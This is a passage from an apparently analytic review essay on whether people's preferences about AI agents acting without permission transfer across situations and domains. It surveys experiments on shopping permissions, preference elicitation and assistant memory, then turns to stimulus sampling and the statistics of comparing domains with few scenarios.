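How much weight people give to permission matters especially for an agent that could act without asking. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments that measured something close to this, with about 210 people in each. Participants compared an algorithm with a human expert who would do the same job, which was investing money in two experiments and choosing someone for a date in the third. Each adviser either acted automatically or left the final decision to the participant.

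Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how many points their preference moved towards the algorithm when they had the final say, and when they were promised better results from it.

| | Investing, imagined | Investing £1 | Dating, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant has the final say | 0.5 | No clear effect | 1.7 |
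| Algorithm promises better results | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Having the final say mattered more than three times as much in dating as in the imagined investment. In investing, better results mattered far more than having the final say, while in dating they mattered slightly less. A rule letting an agent act alone whenever it gets better results would therefore suit these investors much better than the people looking for a date.

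The comparison between control and results is less reliable than the comparison of control alone, because "better results" meant different things in each domain. It meant an expected return of 21% instead of 3% for investing, and a match that was 95% accurate instead of 75% for dating. A sevenfold increase in return could outweigh almost any other consideration, and a smaller increase might have made control look more important.

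The experiment with money is some evidence that investors care little about control, since participants knew that their choice could affect what they were paid. But they were investing only £1, which the researchers had given them. People may be happy to let an algorithm invest £1 and still insist on approving what it does with their savings.

Schaap and colleagues suggest that people want more control when success is hard to define or a decision touches on their identity. Both conditions are more likely in dating than in investing. A preference for more control in dating could reflect a general consideration that applies in every domain, or a specific norm that people should choose their own partners. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because dating differs from investing in both respects.

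### The agent's role within a domain

The weight of a consideration may also depend on the agent's role. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) compared two roles at the same clothing company, which wanted to avoid forced labour and pay workers fairly. In one version, the company needed someone to apply outside standards it had already adopted, and in the other it needed someone to decide what the standards should be.

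In one study, 302 people in the US rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 for applying existing rules and 34.5 for making rules. On average, people had almost no preference between an AI and a human for checking compliance, but clearly preferred a human for making moral decisions.

The reasons people gave also changed with the role. When the job was to apply rules, 35% mentioned that AI has no selfish motives, compared with 18% when the job was to make them. The share who said that moral decisions need human qualities was 33% when the job was to apply rules and 52% when it was to make them. Both versions had the same company, workers and temptation to cut costs, so people's considerations can shift even within a domain.

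For AI that applies rules, the pattern was fairly similar across products. In four other experiments, participants read that either an AI or a human checked a company's ethical standards. Those who read about an AI were more willing to buy running shoes, milk or T-shirts, by about 0.3 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. For a bank, the difference was about one point, but this score also included how appropriate people found the checker's actions.

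Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this preference to the belief that AI has no ulterior motives, but the evidence for this is mixed. In one experiment, they told some participants that the checker had previously put profit ahead of ethics. If the belief fully explained the preference, this information should have removed the AI's advantage, but willingness to buy fell by about 1.3 points for both the AI and the human, and the AI kept its small lead.

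These experiments measured willingness to buy and expected ethical outcomes, not whether people find an agent's action acceptable. They still suggest that a developer should match the agent's role as well as its domain before reusing the weight given to a consideration. An access-control agent might check a courier's delivery number against a list, or decide whether a stranger's reason for entering is good enough. People may value the agent's impartiality in the first job but want human judgement in the second, even though both jobs are in the same domain.

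## Does one person's preference in one situation predict the same person's preference in another?

An agent usually works for one person, so its developer needs to know how well that person's earlier answers predict their next one. Group averages can hide this, as the example of Ruth and Omar showed. Here Ruth, Omar and a third person, Lena, rate on a scale from 1 to 7 an agent that acts without asking.

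| | Home energy | Health support |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: Ruth | 6 | 2 |
| Case A: Omar | 4 | 4 |
| Case A: Lena | 2 | 6 |
| *Case A: average* | *4* | *4* |
| Case B: Ruth | 6 | 3 |
| Case B: Omar | 5 | 2 |
| Case B: Lena | 4 | 1 |
| *Case B: average* | *5* | *2* |

In case A the averages are identical, but Ruth and Lena swap ranks. In case B the average falls by three points, but everyone keeps the same rank.

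A correlation measures how well people's ratings in one domain predict their ratings in another. It runs from 1, when the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, through 0, when neither helps predict the other, to −1, when they move in exactly opposite directions. The correlation is −1 in case A and 1 in case B. Even with a correlation of 1, an agent would also need to know that health ratings are three points lower to predict a person's health rating from their rating in the other domain.

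### When may a shopping agent buy without asking?

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested how well a person's answers about shopping predict their other answers about shopping. Fifteen people judged cases in which an agent had found a piece of clothing or a hotel room. They played a shopper with a given history and chose the furthest step they would allow the agent to take: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

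Each set of cases started from favourable conditions. The item suited the shopper's taste, the product information settled the shopper's main concern (such as whether a shoe was wide enough), the price was normal, and the shopper could return the item. The researchers then changed one condition at a time, or sometimes two or more. There were 18 versions for each of 15 shoppers, or 270 cases in total. One of the researchers judged them all, and the other 14 people judged 60 each.

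Even under favourable conditions, people withheld permission for the agent to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers, so whether someone likes an item is a poor predictor of whether they will let the agent buy it. The other conditions affected people's answers to different degrees, and people agreed about some conditions much more than others.

| Condition changed | How often two people gave the same answer |
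|---|---|
| The sale is final | 71% |
| Evidence about the main concern is missing or contradictory | 56% |
| Stock is low | 55% |
| The price is higher or lower | 39% |
| The item suits the shopper's taste poorly | 34% |

Nearly everyone wanted to confirm a purchase first when the sale was final, so one rule could serve most people. An agent would need to know each person's preferences on price and taste. When the evidence was weak, low stock made people more cautious, but it led the 16 AI models in the study to buy more often if their instructions gave them the most freedom.

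Shimizu and colleagues then tried to predict in which cases each person would permit an automatic purchase. A simple statistical model fitted to some of a person's answers predicted the rest correctly 82% of the time on average. They also tested 80 combinations of an AI model and an instruction, with instructions ranging from asking whenever in doubt to "just buy the best match". Even the combination that best fitted each person's earlier answers was right only 72% of the time. Always predicting the person's most common answer was right 68% of the time.

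About 30 to 40 answers were enough to reach a typical accuracy of 79%. Changing the instruction had less effect because it mainly changed how often the agent bought things, while people differed over what it should buy. The same statistical method was also less accurate when the researchers fitted it to other people's answers, so it was capturing something specific to each person.

This is good evidence of transfer from one product to another, but the test was fairly easy. The same 18 versions recurred with different shoppers, so a new case often had the same conditions as one the person had already judged. People were also playing a role, with no money at stake. Nobody judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement between people may be inconsistency rather than a lasting difference.

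### Learning from choices or from a description

Thirty answers is a lot to ask of a user, who might prefer to describe what she wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 267 US adults. Participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves, and the AI tried to predict those choices. Any of these decisions, including the AI's, could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

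| What the AI knew about the person | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Seeing thirteen of a person's choices made the AI's predictions nine percentage points more accurate than its guesses about people in general. Two difficult choices were enough to match the written instructions. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better, so nearly everyone chose it and the choice revealed little about the person. Easy questions about agents probably reveal little too. Asking someone whether an agent may switch off a forgotten light would tell a developer less about them than asking whether it may reschedule the washing.

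The written instructions did worse largely because people left things out. When an AI wrote a description from the same 13 choices, predictions based on it were 73% correct. Predictions from choices were more accurate than predictions from instructions for 46% of participants and less accurate for 28%. Among participants for whom the source made a difference, 56% picked the one that worked better for them, which is not clearly better than chance.

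None of this evidence tests transfer across domains, because every question was about a lottery. Ellis and Huang also designed the later pairs to resemble the earlier ones. Five differed only slightly, two had prizes ten times larger, and the other six kept the same structure but changed the probabilities.

Even within such a narrow task, people's choices can shift in ways that are hard to predict. For example, many people who prefer a certain $10 to an 80% chance of $15 also prefer a 20% chance of $15 to a 25% chance of $10. Under standard economic theory, dividing both chances by four should not change the preference. About three-quarters of participants showed at least one reversal of this general kind. Predictions were less accurate for participants who showed more reversals, especially predictions based on written instructions.

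### Five decisions about resuscitation

Participants in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* trained an agent to make end-of-life decisions for them. Their individual answers were more consistent across scenarios than their explanations imply. They attributed 57 of their 75 decisions to details of the scenario, which would suggest that a person's preference in one scenario does little to predict their preference in the next.

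| Scenario | People who wanted CPR, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| A sudden but treatable illness | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, with one to two years to live | 8 |
| Long-term dependence and the cost of a nursing home | 6 |
| Bedbound after aggressive treatment | 3 |
| Weeks to live, with the family in disagreement | 3 |

Eleven of the 15 people changed their answer at least once. But 14 of the 15 followed a simple pattern. If they wanted CPR in one scenario, they also wanted it in every scenario where more people wanted it. The three who refused CPR for a treatable illness refused it in every scenario. People seem to have broadly agreed about which situations were worse, but differed over how bad a situation had to be before they would refuse CPR.

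On this reading, a person's standing relative to the others carried over between scenarios, even though their answer often did not. Of the 12 people who wanted CPR for an infection, 8 still wanted it for terminal cancer and 4 did not, so an agent that knew only the first answer could not have reliably predicted the second. The pattern needs testing on other people because its order comes from the same 15 people's answers.

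Participants seldom changed the general values they said mattered in daily life, such as independence or time with family. They more often revised their goals of care, such as prolonging life or avoiding suffering, and how much pain or expense they would accept to live longer. Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one preference.

Knowing these values did not help the agent much. Its recommendation matched the person's first choice in 56 of 75 cases. Recommending the majority answer for each scenario would have matched in 53, although nobody could have known those answers in advance. The study reports a higher agreement of 86.7% because it also counts nine cases in which the agent recommended the opposite of what the person had chosen and the person then accepted its reasoning.

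People's explanations don't always reveal when their preferences change. Two participants changed their answers between scenarios, but neither said that a scenario had influenced them.

### Assistants that apply a preference in the wrong situation

Many AI assistants store what users tell them and add it to later conversations. If people's preferences depend on the situation, an assistant has to decide when a stored preference applies, and several tests from 2026 suggest that models do this badly.

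Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, gave models the preferences of invented users, such as a liking for jokes, emojis or a nickname, and asked for formal messages to recipients such as a tax official or a bank. Among the large commercial models, the share of unsuitable preferences that ended up in the messages ranged from 41% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Gemini 3 Pro. One loan application addressed the loan officer as "Financial Wizard". Telling the models to use only suitable preferences cut these figures to 22% and 13% respectively, and only slightly reduced the use of suitable ones.

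In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user's preference and request were the same, but the preference suited only one situation. For instance, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation he can afford hand-poured coffee, and in the other he has only enough credit for coffee from an urn.

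When the eight models wrote their own answers, they relied on the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and handled both situations properly in only 4% to 18%. They did better when choosing from four ready-made replies, with the best model succeeding in 66% of pairs. Recognising a suitable answer therefore seems easier for them than producing one.

These figures depend on the researchers' view of when a preference applies. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 advised the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later, which counted as a failure. Some people who drink only hand-poured coffee would agree with that advice. Lu and colleagues also left out answers that offered one option for each situation, although a user might find such an answer helpful. The tests show that models often fail to adjust to changed circumstances, but the researchers did not ask real users which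 answer they wanted.

A preference from one part of a person's life can also affect a model's answers about another. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions about one area, such as health, along with memories from others, such as education or relationships. An irrelevant memory affected the typical model's answer in 53% of cases, and the rate ranged from 4% to 91% across models. These rates overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for difficult cases and counted a failure if any one of three answers went wrong.

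When Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only memories worded much like the question, the spillover disappeared, but the models failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of the cases that needed them, up from 20%. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept all the memories but grouped them by domain. On the same test, their best version reduced spillover by 8.8% on average without making the assistants less useful.

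Pulipaka and colleagues did not test agents that use tools, where misapplying a preference could have worse consequences than an odd joke in a letter. If a user tells an agent "don't bother asking me" about her laundry, the agent could later apply that instruction to her medical records.

### Do preferences transfer between domains?

The predictions about purchases, lotteries and resuscitation each stay within one domain, and they show that a person's answers there carry some information about her other answers in that domain. But prediction can fail even within a domain. Fell's energy agents misjudged what people thought about car charging after interviews on other energy topics. There is much less evidence that a person's answers in one domain predict her answers in another.

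The most direct test comes from Shimizu and colleagues, who fitted a model to one person's answers about clothes and used it to predict the same person's answers about hotels, and vice versa. The model scored 0.31 to 0.32 across domains, about what guessing among the three options would achieve, compared with 0.83 to 0.91 when predicting answers in the same domain. But that person was one of the researchers, and nobody else judged enough cases for the same test.

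The failure also has more than one possible explanation. Across all 15 people, half of the answers about hotels allowed an automatic purchase, compared with a quarter of those about clothes. If this person was also more permissive about hotels, a model trained on the clothes answers would have asked for confirmation too often, even if price and evidence mattered to the person equally in both domains. The result shows that the permissions did not transfer, but not whether the importance of price and evidence did. The data-permission study has a similar ambiguity for the participant who was permissive in some domains and strict in others.

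Product tastes transfer better, at least between similar domains. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the histories of real Amazon customers to predict how many stars they would give home and kitchen products. With no history, GPT-5's predictions were off by 0.43 stars on average. Adding the same customers' electronics reviews reduced the average error to 0.30, but adding their book reviews helped little.

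The researchers suggest that people look for similar things in electronics and kitchen products, such as durability and a trusted brand. This seems plausible because book reviews didn't help, as they should have if reviews showed only how generous a customer was with stars. A developer might then expect permissions to transfer more easily from home energy to home security than to health support. That is still a guess, because someone who likes a brand of kettle may not want an agent to buy one for them.

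Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of topics in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave an AI people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences, then had it predict the same people's answers in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to politics. On a seven-point scale, its average error would be about 1.5 points, compared with 1.6 without any information about the person. Giving it only basic facts such as age, income and political party worked almost as well as giving it the full set of answers.

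The AI's predictions of people's relative standing had an average correlation of 0.20 with their real answers, slightly better than the 0.15 it achieved when it knew only the basic facts. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 questions, so there was some transfer, but it was weak. Better models might predict more from the same answers, so people may be more consistent than this result suggests.

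Nobody has yet reported, across many domains, how well the permissions a person would give an AI agent in one domain predict those they would give in another. Wheeler and colleagues could have tested this, because each of their respondents judged a task in all nine domains, but they did not do so in their main analysis. They found that a respondent's general attitude to AI added little to predictions of how much automation that respondent wanted, after controlling for other factors, including trust in the agent for the particular task.

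Suppose permission ratings in two domains had a correlation of 0.20 and the same spread. If Ruth were two points more permissive than average about her laundry, we would predict that she was 0.4 points more permissive than average about her medicine. That difference is too small to decide whether an agent may call her sister.

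## What can be concluded from a small set of scenarios?

Researchers usually represent a domain with only a few scenarios, so a difference between two domains may come from the scenarios they happened to choose. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared two ways for a software agent to explain its actions, and people's preference between them reversed between scenarios.

Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people, who all compared full and contrastive explanations in six scenarios. A full explanation lists the goals and facts behind an action, while a contrastive explanation gives only the reason for doing one thing instead of another. For example, a robot making pancakes mixes the batter by hand because it has no mixer. The full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and has no mixer. The contrastive explanation mentions only the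 missing mixer.

| Scenario | What the agent did | Which explanation people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pancake robot took the ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive |
| 2 | The pancake robot mixed the batter by hand | Contrastive |
| 3 | The pancake robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | Full |
| 4 | A rescue drone with a low battery headed for a charging station | Full |
| 5 | The rescue drone handed supplies to a rescuer | No clear preference |
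| 6 | The rescue drone flew to the depot to collect supplies | No clear preference, with people split into two camps |

A researcher who had used only scenarios 1 and 2 would have concluded that people prefer contrastive explanations, while one who had used only scenarios 3 and 4 would have concluded the opposite. Both results would have been statistically convincing, because if people had no preference, a result as lopsided as any of these four would occur fewer than four times in a thousand.

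Comparing the two domains using one scenario from each would have been just as unreliable. Scenarios 1 and 4 suggest that the preference does not transfer, because people prefer contrastive explanations in the kitchen and full ones in a rescue. Scenarios 3 and 4 suggest that it does, because people prefer full explanations in both. Of the nine possible pairs, two show a reversal, one shows agreement and six show a clear preference in only one domain. But the preference also reverses within the kitchen, between scenarios 2 and 3, where the same robot is making the same pancakes.

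Winikoff suggests that the result in scenario 3 arose because the contrastive explanation gave the reason for using a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, which people may not have been wondering about, and left out that the first side was ready. The contrastive explanation in scenario 4 similarly leaves out the low battery, the obvious reason to fly to a charging station. People may therefore like short explanations as long as they include the main reason. That rule could hold in both domains, but a researcher who had seen only scenarios 1 and 2 would have had no reason to consider it.

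Across the same six scenarios, the results for trust were consistent between the two domains, although those for preference were not. Winikoff also gave some participants only contrastive explanations and others only full ones, then asked how much they trusted the agent after each set of three scenarios. Median trust on a five-point scale was higher with contrastive explanations in both domains: 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot, and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone.

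### Why more participants cannot replace more scenarios

Stimulus sampling means using several scenarios to represent a category, so that a finding does not depend on a single scenario. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) argues that a study with one example per category has, in effect, a sample size of one, however many people take part.

They also showed how easily experts miss the problem. They sent psychologists a description of an invented study in which a man and a woman asked 1,020 strangers for directions. The man got directions from 88% of the people he asked and the woman from 57%, and the researcher concluded that gender makes a difference. When the description referred to a "male accomplice" and a "female accomplice", fewer than 15% of the faculty members who replied objected that the study had used only one man and one woman.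 When the description used the names Frank Miller and Judy Tendore instead, 63% raised that objection.

The limits of a study of AI agents are also easier to see when its results are stated in terms of the scenarios tested. Suppose people are less accepting of an agent that calls a user's sister than of one that runs the washing machine at 3 a.m. Stated this way, the result clearly might not apply to booking an appointment or turning down the heating. This is harder to notice if the study reports only that people accept agents less in health support than in home energy.

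Wells and Windschitl had seen the problem produce contradictory results in research on child witnesses. Some studies found that mock jurors believed children less than adults, some found the opposite, and others found no difference. Most used films of one child and one adult reading the same testimony. Wells and two other colleagues then filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between age groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier results had therefore depended mostly on which child and which adult were filmed.

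Recruiting more jurors would have measured more precisely how credible those two people were, but revealed nothing about other children and adults. It can even do harm when the two groups really differ. Suppose that adults are more credible on average, but the researcher happens to film an unusually credible child and an unusually unconvincing adult. With few jurors, the researcher might find no significant difference, but with many, they would confidently conclude that children are more credible. Wells and Windschitl call this a "diametrical error". In an example where the two groups' credibility overlaps by half, they put the chance of picking such a misleading pair at 10.7%.

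A second or third scenario per domain helps less than one might expect. Suppose acceptance does not differ between two domains, and a researcher picks two scenarios from each. There is still a one in three chance that both scenarios from one domain will score higher than both from the other. With three scenarios per domain, the chance that all three from one will score higher than all three from the other is one in ten.

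Recent studies often use only a few scenarios per category. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) uses two for each purpose of writing to make its results more general. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, has 24 written scenarios, three for each of eight areas. Wheeler and colleagues used five tasks per domain.

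### How precise can a comparison between domains be?

A simple model separates the problem of too few scenarios from the problem of too few people. It treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = domain + scenario + person + error

A person's rating of a scenario can be treated as the sum of four parts. The first is the domain's average over all the scenarios a researcher might have written. The second is how far this scenario lies above or below that average, the third is how permissive the person is, and the fourth is everything else, such as a moment's inattention. Suppose Ruth rates a laundry scenario in home energy, where the average is 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The scenario is easier to accept than most, which adds 0.5. Ruth is permissive, which adds 0.8, but she is in a bad mood, which takes off 0.3. Her rating is therefore 3.0.

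*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes more complete models of this kind, which also let the difference between conditions vary from person to person. It warns that researchers who ignore the variation between the words, faces or stories in a study often report effects that are unlikely to appear again with a new set.

Let *s* be the spread between scenarios within a domain, measured as a standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical scenario lies from the domain's average. If a researcher picks *k* scenarios at random, the average of those scenarios will typically miss the domain's average by *s*/√*k*. Comparing two domains combines two such errors. The standard error of the difference, meaning its typical error due to chance, therefore cannot fall below

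*s* × √(2/*k*)

This formula does not include the number of people. If *s* is 0.6, the limit is 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85 with one scenario per domain and 0.6 × √(2/9) ≈ 0.28 with nine.

The next table adds the uncertainty that comes from people. It assumes a spread of 0.9 between people and 0.8 for error, and that a different person gives each rating.

| Scenarios per domain | Standard error with 100 ratings per domain | With 1,000 ratings per domain | With unlimited ratings |
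|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

A study with nine scenarios and 100 ratings per domain is far more precise than one with a single scenario and a million ratings. To be reasonably confident that two domains differ, a researcher needs a gap of about two standard errors between them. With one scenario per domain, that gap is 1.7 points, which is over 40% of the scale.

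The researcher with one scenario per domain would not see this problem in her results, because her data contain no information about how much scenarios vary. An ordinary analysis leaves that variation out, so with 1,000 ratings per domain she would calculate a standard error of about 0.05 instead of 0.85. Even if the two domains had the same average, she would find a "significant" difference about 90% of the time.

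The same reasoning applies to the 0.89-point gap between travel and mental health in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. If all nine domains truly had the same average, the choice of five tasks per domain would by itself produce a gap between the highest and lowest domains of about 0.8 points if *s* were 0.6, and about 0.4 if *s* were 0.3. The observed gap is therefore convincing evidence of a difference between domains only if tasks within a domain are fairly similar.

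### Orders, weights and standing need several scenarios too

Comparing two options within the same scenario avoids part of the problem. If people rate the laundry scenario once with an agent that asks first and once with an agent that acts without asking, whatever makes laundry easy to accept affects both ratings and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. The researcher can therefore get a more precise estimate of how much asking permission changes the ratings than of how acceptable people find the agent's behaviour overall.

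But the difference between the options can also vary from scenario to scenario. Winikoff's participants compared two explanations within each scenario, and their preference still reversed. The formula applies again, where *s* is now how much the effect of the change varies. If the weight of permission varies by 0.3 between scenarios, and the researcher uses three scenarios per domain, the standard error of the difference in weight between two domains is at least 0.24.

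For one person's standing, too few scenarios cause the opposite mistake, making preferences seem to transfer less than they do. Suppose that standing transfers perfectly, so that someone who is 0.9 points more permissive than average in home energy is also 0.9 points more permissive than average in health support. If each person rated one scenario per domain, error in the ratings would lower the correlation between the two domains to 0.56, given the spreads used in the table. With nine scenarios per domain, the correlation would be 0.92. A modest correlation between two single answers is therefore weak evidence that people's standing changes between domains.

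### From four domains to a fifth

A developer often wants to know about a domain that no survey has covered. In an invented example, a researcher measures how acceptable people find agents that act unasked in four domains, on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages are 2.4 for home energy, 2.1 for social media, 2.0 for access control and 1.5 for health support. What do these averages imply about a fifth domain, such as legal advice?

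The best guess is the mean of the four domains, which is 2.0. To estimate how wrong it might be, the researcher first measures how much the domains vary. They differ from the mean by 0.4, 0.1, 0 and −0.5. Their squares are 0.16, 0.01, 0 and 0.25, which add up to 0.42. Dividing by three, one less than the number of domains, gives 0.14, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.37.

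The prediction for a new domain has two sources of uncertainty. The new domain will differ from the true mean of all domains, and four domains give only a rough estimate of that mean. Together they give a standard error of

0.37 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 0.42

For a 95% interval from four domains, the researcher multiplies the standard error by 3.18. This is larger than the 1.96 used for large samples because four domains give only a rough estimate of the spread. The result is 2.0 ± 1.3, or about 0.7 to 3.3.

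The average in the fifth domain, legal advice, could fall well to either side of the scale's midpoint of 2, so people could clearly reject the agent's behaviour or clearly accept it. The developer has learned little except that an extreme average is unlikely. A single action in legal advice could score even further from 2 than the domain's average, because actions within a domain also differ.

The 95% confidence interval for the mean of all domains, about 1.4 to 2.6, is the wrong one to report here, because it estimates the average across many domains and the developer is about to enter only one. The mistake is easy to make because this interval looks much more informative.

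With nine domains and the same spread, the interval would narrow to about 1.1 to 2.9. Even with an unlimited number, it would run from 1.3 to 2.7, because domains would still differ from each other as much as before. The actual averages from Wheeler and colleagues vary less than the invented ones, and the same calculation gives about 1.4 to 2.7 for the amount of automation people would want in a tenth domain.

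All these intervals depend on the assumptions that the domains are a random sample from a wider set and that their averages are normally distributed. Neither assumption is safe. Researchers choose domains because they are important, familiar or easy to describe, and nobody has a complete list of domains to sample from. If they choose mainly everyday domains, the interval may be far too narrow for an unusual one, such as military planning.

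### When something other than the domain explains the difference

With few scenarios, a researcher can also find a real difference and give the wrong reason for it. Health scenarios usually have higher stakes than laundry scenarios. They may also describe less familiar technology and need more words to explain it. If people reject the agent in health support, any of these differences could be the reason.

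Suppose people care only about stakes, and in every domain they rate low-stakes actions 3 and high-stakes actions 1. A researcher writes five scenarios about home energy, four of them with low stakes, and five about health support, four of them with high stakes. The average rating is then 2.6 for home energy and 1.4 for health support. The researcher reports a gap of 1.2 points between the domains, although people judge both by the same rule.

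A researcher can test whether stakes explain a gap in preferences between two domains by writing low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios for both. In home energy, the agent could delay a load of laundry or turn off the heating on a freezing night. In health support, it could reorder plasters or change a dose of insulin. If the gap disappears when the researcher compares actions with similar stakes, the stakes explained it.

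Whether the original gap is misleading depends on its use. If health agents take more high-stakes actions, the average of 1.4 may be a fair forecast of how people will react to them as a whole. It would still be a bad reason to stop a health agent from taking a low-stakes action, such as reordering plasters.

Familiarity is harder to match across scenarios. Many people have set a timer on a washing machine, but few have run the door system of an office building, so people's doubts about an agent that controls the doors may partly be doubts about the system itself. Researchers can ask participants how familiar they are with each situation and check whether the difference in preferences remains among those who know both.

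Wheeler and colleagues kept their descriptions similar in length, detail and tone, which removes wording as another possible explanation for differences between scenarios. They also gave each scenario its own AI-generated picture, which helped people imagine the task but could have introduced other differences, for instance if one picture looked gloomier than another.

A large gap does not rule out these explanations. Wells and Windschitl point out that comparing the most credible child in their data with the least credible adult would show a huge difference even if age had no effect. A difference in how groups of people react does not rule them out either. If older people object to an agent that calls a relative but not to one that moves the laundry, the reason may be their views about health or their views about relatives.

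### Are scenarios a random sample?

Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* that psychologists should treat scenarios statistically the same way they treat people. Researchers almost always treat their participants as a random sample, which widens the margin of error because other people might have answered differently. They seldom do the same for scenarios, even though they want their conclusions to apply to scenarios they did not use.

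Under Yarkoni's test, a researcher should treat part of her study as random if she could replace it without changing her research question. If she is studying home energy, she could replace the washing machine with a dishwasher but not with a hospital bed, so she should treat the appliance as random. Treating scenarios as random lets her draw conclusions about similar scenarios, but usually makes her estimates less certain.

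Yarkoni's main example is a replication of an experiment on memory. Participants watched a video of a crime, and those who then described the criminal were worse at recognising him later than those who had listed countries and capitals. The replication involved more than 2,000 people at 31 sites, and its organisers reported a "robust" effect in one of two conditions. But everyone had watched the same video. Yarkoni reanalysed the data assuming that the effect varied between videos, but less than it had varied between sites. Under that assumption, the results no longer ruled out an effect of zero for videos in general.

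Yarkoni had to assume how much videos differ, because one video cannot show this. His calculation shows that the confident conclusion depended on assuming that the choice of video makes no difference, but since he assumed the variation, it does not establish that the effect is limited to that video.

Relying on one set of scenarios can mislead a whole field. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives the example of research on the "risky shift", the idea that groups make riskier decisions than individuals. Nearly all of this research used a single set of scenarios, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. Repeating such a study with new people but the same scenarios would reproduce its mistake, so the article recommends using new scenarios as well. For agents, a second survey that reused the first survey's laundry scenario would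 show that the finding holds for other people, but not that it holds for other household tasks.

One objection to treating scenarios as random is that researchers pick them by hand, choosing cases that seem typical, interesting or likely to produce an effect. The formula for the standard error assumes the scenarios were sampled at random. Wells and Windschitl accept that it is often difficult or impossible to define all the possible scenarios and sample from them. They reply that researchers rarely sample participants at random either, and that the analysis is useful regardless.

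That reply is only partly convincing. Survey volunteers choose themselves, but researchers write the scenarios, and a researcher who expects people to distrust health agents can unintentionally write health scenarios that invite distrust. A wider margin of error does not correct for this bias.

*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis, 2025) argues that researchers should worry less about whether their scenarios represent all others and more about whether the scenarios produce an effect for the reason the researchers propose. On this view, five to ten well-chosen scenarios can be more than enough in many situations, and how researchers choose them and whether the results agree across them matter more than the average result.

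*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025) introduces "Mix-and-Match", a repeatable procedure for dividing possible scenarios into types and sampling from each. It also includes a form on which researchers disclose how they selected their scenarios. For AI agents, the types might be combinations of low or high stakes with reversible or irreversible actions. A researcher would then take the same number of scenarios from each type in every domain, which would prevent the uneven mix of stakes in the earlier example.

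The second part is the stimulus plot, a graph of each scenario's result. Some differences between scenarios would appear by chance even if the true effect were the same in all of them, just as five people who each toss 20 coins will not all get ten heads. The plot therefore also shows how much variation to expect from chance, so readers can see whether the scenarios differ by more than that.

Simonsohn applied this to a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if it was intentional. The two overall averages, 2.55 and 3.20, differed clearly, but nearly half of the 20 pairs of scenarios showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who had cut himself, either deliberately because of emotional pain or accidentally while chopping vegetables. People may have wanted to reveal the deliberate cutting to get him help, not because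 they blamed him, and readers couldn't tell this from the overall average.

An average of no difference can be equally misleading. In a study of how people choose partners for a task, participants chose Black partners 23% of the time in one kind of pose and 22% in the other, and the researchers concluded that pose had no influence. But pose had a significant effect for about half of the individual partners, in one direction for some and in the other for the rest. Participants chose one man 47% of the time when his pose was closed and 13% when it was expansive. If differences between individual scenarios cancelled out like this, a researcher could report that a preference transfers between two domains when only its average is the same in both.

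The two approaches are useful for different questions about transfer. A plot of Winikoff's six scenarios would have shown the reversal immediately and prompted a search for the reason, but it would not have shown how often people prefer contrastive explanations in other situations. A developer who wants to predict reactions to a new scenario still has to generalise beyond those in the study, so Yarkoni's warning fully applies. Five to ten scenarios may be enough to discover that stakes matter, but they leave a wide margin of error in a comparison between two domains.

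A small set of scenarios is much better at disproving a general claim than at establishing one. If the result for Scenario 3 is reliable, it is enough to refute the claim that people always prefer contrastive explanations. Similarly, one carefully tested health scenario in which people reject an action that an agent takes without being asked would refute the claim that people accept such actions everywhere, but ten scenarios in which they accept one would not prove that claim.

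### Leaving out a whole domain

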